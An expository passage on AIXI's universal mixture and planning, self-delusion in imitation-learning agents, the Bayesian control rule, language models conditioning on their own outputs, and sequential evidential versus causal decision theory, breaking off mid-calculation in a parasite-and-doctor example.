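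### Every computable environment, weighted by simplicity

AIXI's hypotheses are all the chronological environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, using estimates that never decrease. Some of these programs produce a few percepts and then stop, or run forever without producing another. No general method can filter them all out, so Hutter keeps them. Their probabilities can add up to less than one, so the equals sign in the chronological condition becomes "at most". A function that meets this weaker condition is a *chronological semimeasure*.

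The missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction first. The first step's reward has weight 1/2, the second's has weight 1/4, and so on. If the agent treats the missing probability as death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so it chooses the safe action. If it instead rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one, the risky action would be worth 2 and it would choose that. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

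The universal mixture averages all these hypotheses:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

$K(\nu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment with a 20-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30 bits. Ray Solomonoff had used the same kind of weighting in the 1960s to predict sequences, and Hutter added actions as inputs. The weights favor simple explanations, but no computable environment gets weight zero. The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters every $K(\nu)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could be large enough to affect the agent's early choices.

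AIXI gives every computable environment positive weight, so it has a grain of truth whenever its true environment $\mu$ is computable. Since the weight of $\mu$ is $w = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, the bound of $-\ln w$ on the mixture's total squared error becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For an environment with $K(\mu) = 100$ bits, the bound is about 69 over the agent's whole life.

The weights after a history $h$ of $t$ steps follow from Bayes' rule:

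$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}.$$

As with the slot machine, only percepts change the weights, because the probability of an action doesn't appear in the numerator or denominator of this fraction. In an equivalent version, the hypotheses are deterministic programs. AIXI runs each program on the actions it has taken and discards any program that prints a percept different from the one AIXI saw. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes AIXI's learning as this kind of elimination. The programs receive actions as inputs and don't predict them, so a program can fail only by getting a percept wrong. Hutter's 2000 paper, which uses $y$ for an action, remarks that "the y are pure spectators" in the proof that the mixture's predictions converge.

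### Planning by turns

AIXI chooses its action at step $k$ by the planning recursion, with the universal mixture as its environment model. Written out in full up to the last step $m$ of its lifetime, the rule is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward in percept $e_k$, and the actions and percepts before step $k$ are those that have already happened. The agent works this out from right to left, starting with the last step. The maximum over $a_{k+1}$ stands to the right of the sum over $e_k$, so the agent can choose its second action in the light of the first percept.

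An agent has two pulls on a machine with three levers. Either lever A always pays 1 and B always pays 0, or the reverse, and the agent gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. Lever C always pays 0.6. AIXI does the same calculation with an infinite list of hypotheses instead of two.

With one pull left and no information, A and B are each worth 0.5, so the agent should pull C. With two pulls left, suppose it starts with A. If A pays, the weight on "A pays" becomes 1, and the agent pulls A again for another 1. If A doesn't pay, the agent knows that B does, and pulls B for 1. Starting with A is therefore worth

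$$0.5\times(1+1)+0.5\times(0+1)=0.5+1=1.5.$$

Starting with C reveals nothing about the other two levers. The best second pull is then C again, for a total of 1.2. So the agent starts with A or B, which are equally good.

| Plan | Total if A pays | Total if B pays | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A, then A | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A, then B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A, then C | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
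| A, then the lever that pays | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every plan that fixes both pulls in advance is worth 1.2 or less. Pulling A first is the best choice only because the agent foresees that it will learn from the payout which lever pays and will act on this knowledge. Compared with C, the first pull loses 0.1 in expected reward and the second gains 0.4.

Whether the agent explores depends on how many pulls it has left. With $n$ pulls, finding the paying lever first is worth $n-0.5$, and always pulling C is worth $n$ times C's payout. If C paid 0.9, exploring would be worthwhile only with more than five pulls left.

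### One policy or many actions

The agent could also arrive at the same behaviour by listing every complete policy before the first pull, computing the expected total reward of each, and committing to the best. This is Savage's rule for a single decision, with policies as the acts and whole histories as the outcomes. The three-lever machine allows 21 policies. If the agent starts with A or B, it can see two different payouts and assign any of three levers to each, so nine policies start with A and nine with B. C has only one possible payout, so three policies start with it. The recursion avoids comparing all 21 by picking the best of three levers after each of the five possible combinations of first lever and payout, and then picking the best first lever.

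For two steps, the proof that the methods agree is short. A policy consists of a first action $a_1$ and a function $f$ that gives a second action for each first percept. Its expected utility is

$$\sum_{e_1}\nu(e_1\,\|\,a_1)\sum_{e_2}\nu(e_2\mid a_1e_1f(e_1))\,(r_1+r_2).$$

For a given $a_1$, write $G(e_1,a_2)$ for the term that belongs to first percept $e_1$ when the second action is $a_2$. The function $f$ can assign an action to each percept separately, and changing the action for one percept leaves the terms for all the others alone. Choosing the best function is therefore the same as choosing the best action in each term:

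$$\max_f\sum_{e_1}G(e_1,f(e_1))=\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}G(e_1,a_2).$$

The right side is one round of the recursion. The agent will also still prefer the planned action when it gets there. Once it has seen $e_1$, the first reward is a constant and the factor $\nu(e_1\,\|\,a_1)$ multiplies every option equally, so neither affects which second action is best. The factor is equal across options because, under the chronological condition, the probability of $e_1$ does not depend on the second action. If it did, the agent could favour a second action at the start because it made a good first percept more likely, and would no longer have that reason after seeing the first percept.

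Hutter proves the agreement for the second step of a three-step lifetime and says that the general proof is the same with messier notation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) restates it as a theorem and adds that the policy chosen at the start remains best if the agent always plans up to the same last step. If that last step keeps moving later, the agent may never carry out its plan. For example, a prize might be worth 1 at the first step and grow by 1 every step until the agent collects it. An agent that always looks two steps ahead never collects it, because at each step waiting once more would gain it 1. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits until the tenth and collects 10.

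The environment model must also stay the same. Learning doesn't violate this condition, because the original mixture already implies the weights the agent will have after a payout. But if somebody reset the weights to 0.5 after the first pull, the agent would pull C on the second step, even if it had just seen A pay. It would then earn only 1.1 on average, instead of the 1.5 its plan was worth.

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from sums of rewards to utility functions over whole histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy.

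### Choosing a lever is not news

When the agent has chosen lever A but not yet seen the payout, its weights are still 0.5 and 0.5. Treating the action as an intervention gives the same result. The hidden state is which lever pays, and striking out the action's causes leaves its probability alone, so

$$P(\text{payout}\mid do(A))=0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5.$$

A payout then raises the weight on "A pays" to $0.5\times1/0.5=1$. In general, the agent intervenes on its actions and conditions on its percepts. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) derives this rule from the calculus of causal interventions and treats the agent's actions "as if they were known beforehand".

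Suppose that 80% of past players chose the lever that paid, perhaps because some of them had a tip. An agent that conditioned on its own choice, and counted itself as one of these players, would raise the probability that A pays to 0.8 as soon as it settled on A, and would do the same for B if it settled on B. With a single pull, it would therefore prefer either lever to C. AIXI values A and B at 0.5 each and pulls C. This seems right for an agent that has had no tip, because it calculates its choice from only the weights of 0.5, so the choice can't depend on which lever pays.

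AIXI is not quite a causal decision theorist, however, because its hypotheses don't specify what causes what. They only give the probabilities of percepts for each series of inputs. In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what the opaque box held only *after* it chooses. The contents are therefore a later percept, and a chronological environment may let them depend on the choice, even though the predictor filled the box beforehand. Suppose AIXI gives weight $p$ to an environment in which the opaque box turns out full exactly when the agent takes it alone, and the rest to one in which the box is full half the time whatever the agent does. Taking one box is then better by

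$$999{,}000\,p-1{,}000\,(1-p)=1{,}000{,}000\,p-1{,}000,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 0.001. A causal theorist would object that the first environment mistakes a correlation for an effect, but AIXI has no way of expressing the difference.

### Updating on actions the agent only intends

Hutter's *Open Problems* also mentions a design in which the agent's actions are random variables with their own universal distribution, and the agent conditions on them. Whether this is safe depends on which actions it conditions on. Suppose the gambler from earlier plays the three-lever machine, always starting with A, then repeating A if it pays and switching to B if it doesn't. In the joint distribution of his actions and payouts, the sequence A, A occurs only when the first pull pays, so the expected total given that sequence is 2. Given A, B, the first pull fails and the second pays, for a total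 of 1.

An agent that used these numbers to evaluate its plans would choose to pull A twice and expect a total of 2, as though its intention to repeat A made the first pull pay out. But an agent that fixes both pulls in advance gets 1 on average. The chronological condition fails because the probability that the first pull pays out is 1 or 0 depending on the second action. The plan is also time inconsistent, because the agent will want to switch to B if the first pull doesn't pay out.

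In a footnote to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter report a problem of this kind in Hutter's 2005 book. The book contains an alternative form of the universal mixture. They say that, combined with one version of the value function, it can be seen as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance. According to an unpublished result of theirs, this form isn't a chronological semimeasure. They don't explain how it fails, so the gambler only illustrates what can go wrong.

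### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them. At every later step, the recursion inserts the action with the highest expected reward, so the agent can't account for the possibility that it will do something else. It therefore can't consider its own history of not following its plans, or a fault that corrupts its actions before they reach the environment. Self-AIXI, a later variant, can learn from such a history because it predicts its own later choices.

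AIXI's rewards also can't depend on how likely it was to choose the action it took. For example, no environment in AIXI's class can reward pulling lever A only if the agent had given that choice a probability below one half, because an environment receives the action but not its probability. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proves an impossibility theorem using a problem in which the reward for a decision depends heavily on that probability, and explains that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because its framework excludes such problems. The paper notes that critics have called this restriction unrealistic.

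AIXI doesn't treat its actions as evidence, but they still determine what it observes. If lever C pays 0.9 and there are only two pulls, AIXI pulls C twice, predicts both payouts perfectly and never finds out which of the other levers pays. Hutter gives a harsher example with two possible environments. In one, taking action 0 first gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and taking action 1 first gives no reward forever. In the other, the effects are swapped. After one step, the agent knows which environment it is in, but it can no longer change its rewards. No policy can do well in both environments, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good results for AIXI or any other agent.

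Finally, AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. Programs can approximate every one of those hypotheses from below, but AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any of them. This matters when the environment contains something that reasons like AIXI. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses, and the convergence results no longer apply. Hutter suspects that most other classes of environments have the same problem, because the agent that plans best for a class tends to fall outside it. In 2009 he called this the most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems. Researchers have since used hypothetical devices called reflective oracles to find a class of environments that does contain its own optimal agents.

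## The prize-or-frog problem and mistaking one's own action for evidence

AIXI can't mistake its own actions for evidence, because its hypotheses don't assign probabilities to actions. Many newer agents use models that do. A *sequence model* predicts the next item in a series from the items before it, as a language model predicts the next word. If engineers train one on records of an expert at work, it learns a joint model, a single distribution over the expert's actions and the percepts that follow them. This predictor can be turned into an agent that, at each step, predicts what the expert would do next and does it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a problem with two boxes to explain how this can fail.

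### An imitator without the expert's knowledge

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows which box is which and always opens the one with the prize. The model's training records list the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model predicts well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is correct because this expert always chooses the box with the prize.

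Now the model has to act in the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it samples a box from its own 50:50 prediction and gets box 1. Let the hidden state $s$ be the number of the box with the prize. If the model conditions on its own pick as it did on the expert's, it calculates

$$P(s{=}1\mid a{=}1)=\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0}=1.$$

If the model had picked box 2, it would have become equally certain that the prize was in box 2. Either way it predicts a prize, but half the time it gets a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. If the model instead treats its action as an intervention, the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 0.5, and so does the chance of a prize.

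The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the prize's position had influenced it, which was not true of the imitator's choice. If the imitator could see the prize, the two calculations would agree, because the imitator's choice would add no information about its position.

The imitator can't tell from the records alone which calculation is right. Suppose the expert knows nothing and picks at random, and a host secretly puts the prize in whichever box somebody picks. The records would look the same, but now anyone who picks box 1 will find the prize there, and even the intervention formula gives a probability of 1. The imitator therefore needs to know why the expert's choices matched the prize's location.

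### The factor that intervention removes

In a noisier version, the expert picks the right box 90% of the time. The right box pays out with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. The imitator opens box 1 and gets nothing. The two ways of updating on the action $a$ and the percept $e$ are

$$P(s\mid a,e)=\frac{P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(e\mid s,a)}{\sum_{s'}P(s')\,P(a\mid s')\,P(e\mid s',a)},$$

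$$P(s\mid do(a),e)=\frac{P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a)}{\sum_{s'}P(s')\,P(e\mid s',a)}.$$

For the hypothesis that box 1 is the right one, conditioning gives

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9\times0.2}{0.5\times0.9\times0.2+0.5\times0.1\times0.8}=\frac{0.09}{0.13}\approx0.69,$$

while intervening gives

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8}=0.2.$$

The only difference is the factor $P(a\mid s)$, the expert's probability of opening box 1 in each state. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the everyday parallel of a farmer who learns something about the season from finding a lawn sprinkler on, but not from turning it on himself. The imitator's action still appears in $P(e\mid s,a)$, because an agent learns little from an empty box if it doesn't know which box it opened.

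Suppose the imitator goes on opening box 1 and goes on finding nothing.

| Empty boxes in a row | Belief in box 1 when conditioning | Belief in box 1 when intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 6% |
| 3 | 92% | 1.5% |

The conditioning agent multiplies its odds on box 1 by 9 for each pick and divides them by 4 for each empty box, so it grows more confident with every failure. Its confidence would grow faster with a more accurate expert. If the expert were right only 80% of the time, the two factors would cancel and the agent would stay at 50% however often it failed.

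On average, the agent's picks don't shift its beliefs toward either box. Before its first pick, its confidence in a given box is equally likely to move to 90% or to 10%. The picks make the agent more certain without giving it any evidence about what the boxes contain.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2009) had already described the problem and a remedy in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*. A designer has a list of possible environments and has built a suitable agent for each. Each pair $m$, which they later call an *operation mode*, consists of a hypothesis about percepts and a policy that suits it. The designer doesn't know which mode is right and wants a single agent that behaves as much like it as possible.

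They measure the distance between two agents by *relative entropy*, the average number of extra bits needed to encode what one of them does and sees using the other's probabilities. If every symbol counts as ordinary evidence, the agent with the smallest expected distance is the plain Bayesian mixture, which updates on its own actions and so deludes itself. If past actions enter as interventions, the solution is the *Bayesian control rule*:

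$$P(a\mid h)=\sum_m v(m\mid h)\,P(a\mid m,h),$$

$$v(m\mid hae)=v(m\mid h)\,\frac{P(e\mid m,ha)}{\sum_{m'}v(m'\mid h)\,P(e\mid m',ha)}.$$

As in AIXI, only percepts change the weights $v$. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008; journal version 2010), Ortega and Braun compare the agent to a statistician who draws a simulated data point from her own model. She wouldn't add the point to her data, but if the source she is studying responds to it, she needs the point to interpret the response.

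The 2009 paper includes a small simulation with two modes. The first takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and expects percept 1 with probability 0.6, and the second takes action 0 and expects percept 0 with the same probabilities. When the second mode was correct, the control rule always settled on it, whereas the plain mixture settled on the right mode in some runs and the wrong one in others. The mixture couldn't recover from the wrong mode because its own actions gave that mode an average of 2.5 bits of support per step, while percepts gave only 0.12 bits against it.

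To choose an action, the agent can draw one mode at random, in proportion to the weights, and follow that mode's policy. This is *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Ortega and colleagues tried it with five arms. The best arm paid 75% of the time and the others 25%, and a noisy expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time. They ran the conditioning agent and the intervening agent three times each, for twenty rounds per run. In two of its three runs, the conditioning agent ended up on a wrong arm, and in one of these it pulled that arm 19 times out of 20 for five rewards. In all three of its runs, the intervening agent tried several arms and then mostly pulled the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the results are what one would expect from the table of empty boxes.

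### Sampling an action or maximizing utility

The control rule contains no utilities, so the designer's goals must already be built into the experts' policies, which the agent reproduces along with their mistakes. After one empty box, the intervening agent believes with probability 0.8 that box 2 is the better box, so box 2 yields a prize with probability $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ and box 1 with probability 0.32. An agent that maximizes expected utility on its next pick opens box 2. An agent following the control rule still opens box 1 with probability $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$, which lowers its chance of a prize to about 0.59. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) classes this as probability matching, in which an agent chooses an action about as often as it thinks the action is right.

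The three-lever machine from the last section shows another difference. An expert who knows which of A and B pays 1 never pulls C, the lever that always pays 0.6, so an agent that mixes two such experts never pulls it either. With a single pull, the agent pulls A or B and expects 0.5, while AIXI pulls C and gets 0.6. With two pulls, they do equally well, because starting with A or B is also the best way to explore. In general, an agent that mixes experts can act cautiously or gather information only if some expert would take the same action for other reasons.

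Ortega and Braun accept this because computing the best exploring plan is generally intractable, even for toy problems, whereas their rule only requires updating weights and sampling. They also prove that the agent converges to the right expert's behaviour under certain conditions. Conditions are needed because two hypotheses may agree about every situation that the current policy leads to, and following that policy then never separates them. One of the conditions, boundedness, limits how much chance fluctuations in the evidence can count against the true mode. With high probability, the true mode's weight then never falls below some positive value, so the agent keeps trying its policy.

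Convergence to the expert doesn't guarantee much reward. In Hutter's example, where the first action fixes all later rewards, the rule identifies the right expert after one step, but half the time its first action has already ruled out any reward.

### Conditioning on success

Another popular way to turn a predictor into an agent is to record how well each episode turned out, condition the model on a good result, and sample the actions it then predicts. Ortega and colleagues object that choosing the goal is itself an action of the agent, so conditioning on it can give the model false information about the hidden state.

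Suppose a risky lever always wins on good days and never on bad days, while a safe lever wins 60% of the time on any day. Half of all days are good. An expert who knows what kind of day it is pulls the risky lever on good days and the safe one on bad days, so in the records the risky lever always wins. A model learns from these records but can't tell what kind of day it is. When it conditions on winning, its probability of a good day rises to $0.5/(0.5+0.5\times0.6)=0.625$, and it pulls the risky lever with that probability. It wins about 54% of the time, but would win 60% if it always pulled the safe lever.

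Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a related failure that needs no hidden fact about the world. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A player who chooses at random has a $1/2\times1/4=1/8$ chance of starting with a diamond and winning, and a $1/2\times1/2=1/4$ chance of starting with a heart and winning. A model of these players that conditions on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. It usually starts with a heart because random players rarely follow a first diamond with two more, even though the model itself would always do so. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

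Their remedy is to retrain the model on its own games and condition on winning again. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5. They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite problem of this kind with a win-or-lose reward, provided that the agent can observe the state and that the original players sometimes tried every action.

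### Training with two error signals

Ortega and colleagues propose to correct the self-delusion during training, while the expert is present. The agent predicts the expert's next action, samples an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden state, then reveals what it would have done, but this action is never carried out. The agent's error depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. They call this *counterfactual teaching*. For percepts they use *factual teaching*, in which the agent's error depends on the probability it gave to the percept it actually received.

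This works because the agent chose all the actions in these histories without knowing the hidden state, so the actions contain no information about that state. Across all the training episodes in which the agent opened box 1 and found nothing, the expert recommends box 1 in 26% of cases, which is the probability that the control rule gives. The agent therefore learns the interventional prediction by ordinary supervised learning, without ever having to calculate an intervention.

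But the expert has to be available to comment on situations that the agent got itself into. Ortega and colleagues regarded the problem as open when the agent has only recordings. Once the agent picks a box that the recorded expert didn't, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. More recordings of the same sort don't help, because they may come from episodes with the prize elsewhere.

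Retraining on the agent's own attempts is a less demanding substitute. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on experts who opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same setting, but the other five varied, and only the experts knew their settings. The model learned that the lock was open once an expert had finished with the switches, and it predicted the same after its own guesses. Retraining on its own attempts cut the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. Its success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the retraining mainly taught it to recognize its failures.

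### Language models that read their own answers

A language model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own earlier output. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and then elaborate on it. In 2021 this was largely conjecture about language models, but experiments have since measured similar effects.

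In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked for a final answer with the first answer either shown or hidden. Across all conditions, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. In trials with no new information, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. When the experimenters replaced its answer to an easy question with a wrong one, the model usually corrected it, so it wasn't merely copying the answer it was shown.

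This resembles the imitator's jump from 50% to 90% after its own pick, but Kumaran and colleagues attribute it to a drive for consistency with earlier commitments. Confounding can't account for everything they saw. The same model also weighted contrary advice about two and a half times as heavily as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a long series of trivial additions and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were predicting the most likely continuation of a text that contained mistakes. In this report's terms, the hidden state is the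 kind of author writing the text, and a wrong sum is evidence that the author is careless. The planted errors revealed nothing about how well the model could add, but the model predicted more errors and, by acting on that prediction, produced them.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, or because they worked out each new sum without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats the findings that reasoning removes the effect and that making models larger doesn't.

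Model size did help in another experiment. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a bandit problem with ten arms and a history that repeated one action many times. A model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while one with 27 billion did so only 14% of the time. The histories included the rewards, so a capable model had better evidence than the frequency of its past actions. This would fit Ortega and colleagues' point that delusions matter less when percepts carry a lot of information about the hidden state.

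A similar problem can arise when machines learn to drive by imitation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes an imitator that learns to brake whenever the brake light on its dashboard is already on. The human driver had braked because of a hazard on the road, and the braking turned on the light.

*Do-JEPA* (2026) studies world models, which learn from logs to predict the results of actions and are then used for planning. If a hidden cause influenced both the logged actions and the scene, such a model can attribute the results to the wrong variable even when its prediction error on the logs is low.

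### Whose choices the model describes

Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The box example supports the narrower conclusion that conditioning on one's own action is harmless as long as the agent uses its own action probabilities and not someone else's. The faulty calculation used 0.9 and 0.1 for $P(a\mid s)$, which describe an expert who knew where the prize was. The imitator makes its first pick blindly, so the correct values are 0.5 and 0.5. Its pick is then no evidence of where the prize is, and after box 1 turns out to be empty, conditioning gives 20%, the same as intervening.

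So the designer can either delete the factor or replace it with an accurate one. Deleting it is safer if nobody has a good description of how the agent chooses. But suppose the frog has a smell too faint to notice that still steers the imitator away, so that it picks the right box 60% of the time. Once it has picked box 1, the chance that box 1 is right is 0.6. An imitator that conditions on accurate odds for its own choices gets this right, whereas one that intervenes gets 0.5. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) states that an action counts as an intervention on a variable only if the agent sets that variable independently of its usual causes, as it does when it picks blindly but not when smell guides the pick.

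The same question arises in the parasite problem. If the petting rates come from people who acted on an urge, an agent that decides by calculation repeats the imitator's mistake when it applies those rates to itself. If the rates hold for agents that calculate as it does, petting the kitten is real evidence of infection, and the argument from the boxes gives no reason to ignore it. The argument also gives no reason to ignore the evidence in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's accuracy concerns the agent's own choice. Causal decision theory and sequential action-evidential decision theory, which conditions on the next action, disagree about whether such evidence should influence the decision.

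## The parasite and the doctor: conditioning on the next action or on the whole policy

In a single decision, an evidential agent has only one action to condition on. In a sequence, it could also treat its intentions about later actions as evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to sequences, in which the agent conditions either on its next action or on its whole policy. They find only one way to extend causal decision theory. Their main example adds a doctor to the parasite problem, and each of the three rules recommends a different plan.

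### An agent inside its environment

AIXI and its environment are separate machines that exchange symbols. Everitt and colleagues call such a model *dualistic* and replace it with a *physicalistic* one, in which the agent is part of its environment. The hidden state $s$ may then include facts about the agent that the agent can't observe, such as an infection. The agent's model is a joint distribution over the hidden state and the history:

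$$P(s,h)=P(s)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s,h_i)\,P(e_i\mid s,h_ia_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the history before step $i$. The hidden state is settled at the start and may influence every later action and percept. Any joint distribution factors in this way, so Everitt and colleagues also require the factors to follow the order of causes. Otherwise, striking one out would not represent an intervention.

The factor $P(a_i\mid s,h_i)$ is the probability the agent assigns to taking each action. It must be positive for every action in every state, even though the agent's policy $\pi$ is deterministic. In notes to the paper's code, Leike and Everitt suggest treating these probabilities as partial information about the agent, or as other agents' beliefs about it.

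The agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and adds up the utilities $u(e)$ of its percepts. Each rule prescribes an optimal, time-consistent policy, meaning that at every possible history the planned action has the highest value, given that the agent follows the same policy afterwards.

### Three value functions

Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) conditions the next percept on the next action. Sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) conditions it on the whole remaining policy. Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) intervenes on the next action:

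$$V^{\text{SAEDT}}_\pi(ha)=\sum_e P(e\mid ha)\,\big[u(e)+V^{\text{SAEDT}}_\pi(hae)\big],$$

$$V^{\text{SPEDT}}_\pi(ha)=\sum_e P(e\mid ha,\pi_{t+1:m})\,\big[u(e)+V^{\text{SPEDT}}_\pi(hae)\big],$$

$$V^{\text{SCDT}}_\pi(ha)=\sum_e P(e\mid h,do(a))\,\big[u(e)+V^{\text{SCDT}}_\pi(hae)\big].$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $\pi_{t+1:m}$ is the part of the policy that covers later steps. The value of a history is the value of taking the planned action there, $V_\pi(h)=V_\pi(h\,\pi(h))$, and is zero after the lifetime ends. Everitt and colleagues describe SAEDT's evidence as "what I do next" and SPEDT's as "the kind of agent I am". The two rules are the same at the last step.

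Bayes' rule conditions on events, but a policy is a function. To turn the policy into an event, Everitt and colleagues take the set of all histories consistent with it:

$$\Pi_{t:m}=\{\text{histories in which } a_i=\pi(h_i)\text{ for every } i \text{ from } t \text{ to } m\}.$$

Conditioning on the policy means conditioning on the true history being in the set of histories consistent with that policy. If the policy is to refuse any kitten, the set excludes every history in which the agent meets a kitten and pets it, but includes those in which the agent refuses every kitten it meets or never meets one. The set has positive probability because the agent gives every action positive probability and its lifetime is finite. With an infinite lifetime, the set's probability would usually be zero. For example, an agent that gives each of two actions a probability of 1/2 at every step has a $2^{-n}$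 chance of matching a given policy for $n$ steps.

Expanding each prediction over the hidden state shows where the rules differ:

$$P(e\mid ha)=\sum_s P(s\mid ha)\,P(e\mid s,ha),$$

$$P(e\mid h,\pi_{t:m})=\sum_s P(s\mid h,\pi_{t:m})\,P(e\mid s,h,\pi_{t:m}),$$

$$P(e\mid h,do(a))=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(e\mid s,ha).$$

SAEDT and SCDT differ only in the weights they give to the hidden states. SPEDT can also differ from them in the second factor, because later actions depend on the next percept and so are evidence about it even when the hidden state is known.

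### Seeing the doctor

In the sequential parasite problem, half of all agents are infected. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any infection. Its model gives each choice a probability of 0.5 whether or not it is infected, so the choice is no evidence of infection. If an infected agent skips the doctor, it falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten, while a healthy agent that does so always meets a kitten. As before, an infected agent pets the kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to the agent's payoff, and illness subtracts 10, including for infected agents that meet a kitten before falling ill.

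The calculation starts at the last decision, whether to pet the kitten. Meeting a kitten lowers the probability of infection from 0.5 to $0.1/0.6=1/6$. For both kinds of evidential agent, refusing lowers it further, to 1/21, and petting raises it to 4/9. Refusing is then worth $-10/21\approx-0.48$ and petting $-31/9\approx-3.44$, so they refuse. A causal agent leaves the probability at 1/6, which makes petting worth $-2/3$ and refusing $-5/3$, so it pets.

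At the first step, an SAEDT agent that considers skipping the doctor expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.4 and to meet a kitten with probability 0.6. Skipping the doctor and refusing the kitten is therefore worth

$$0.4\times(-10)+0.6\times\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right)=-\tfrac{30}{7}\approx-4.29.$$

The doctor costs only 4, so it sees the doctor.

An SPEDT agent evaluates the same plan by conditioning on all the histories that fit it. There are three kinds:

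- The agent is infected and falls ill at once: $0.5\times0.5\times0.8\times0.5=0.10$.
- It is infected, meets a kitten and refuses: $0.5\times0.5\times0.2\times0.2=0.01$.
- It is healthy, meets a kitten and refuses: $0.5\times0.5\times1\times0.8=0.20$.

The last 0.5 in the first line is the probability of an idle second action, which the model includes so that every history has two steps. The total is 0.31. Given the plan, the agent is infected with probability $0.11/0.31\approx0.35$, falls ill at once with probability 10/31 and meets a kitten with probability 21/31. The plan's value is

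$$\tfrac{10}{31}\times(-10)+\tfrac{21}{31}\times\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right)=-\tfrac{110}{31}\approx-3.55,$$

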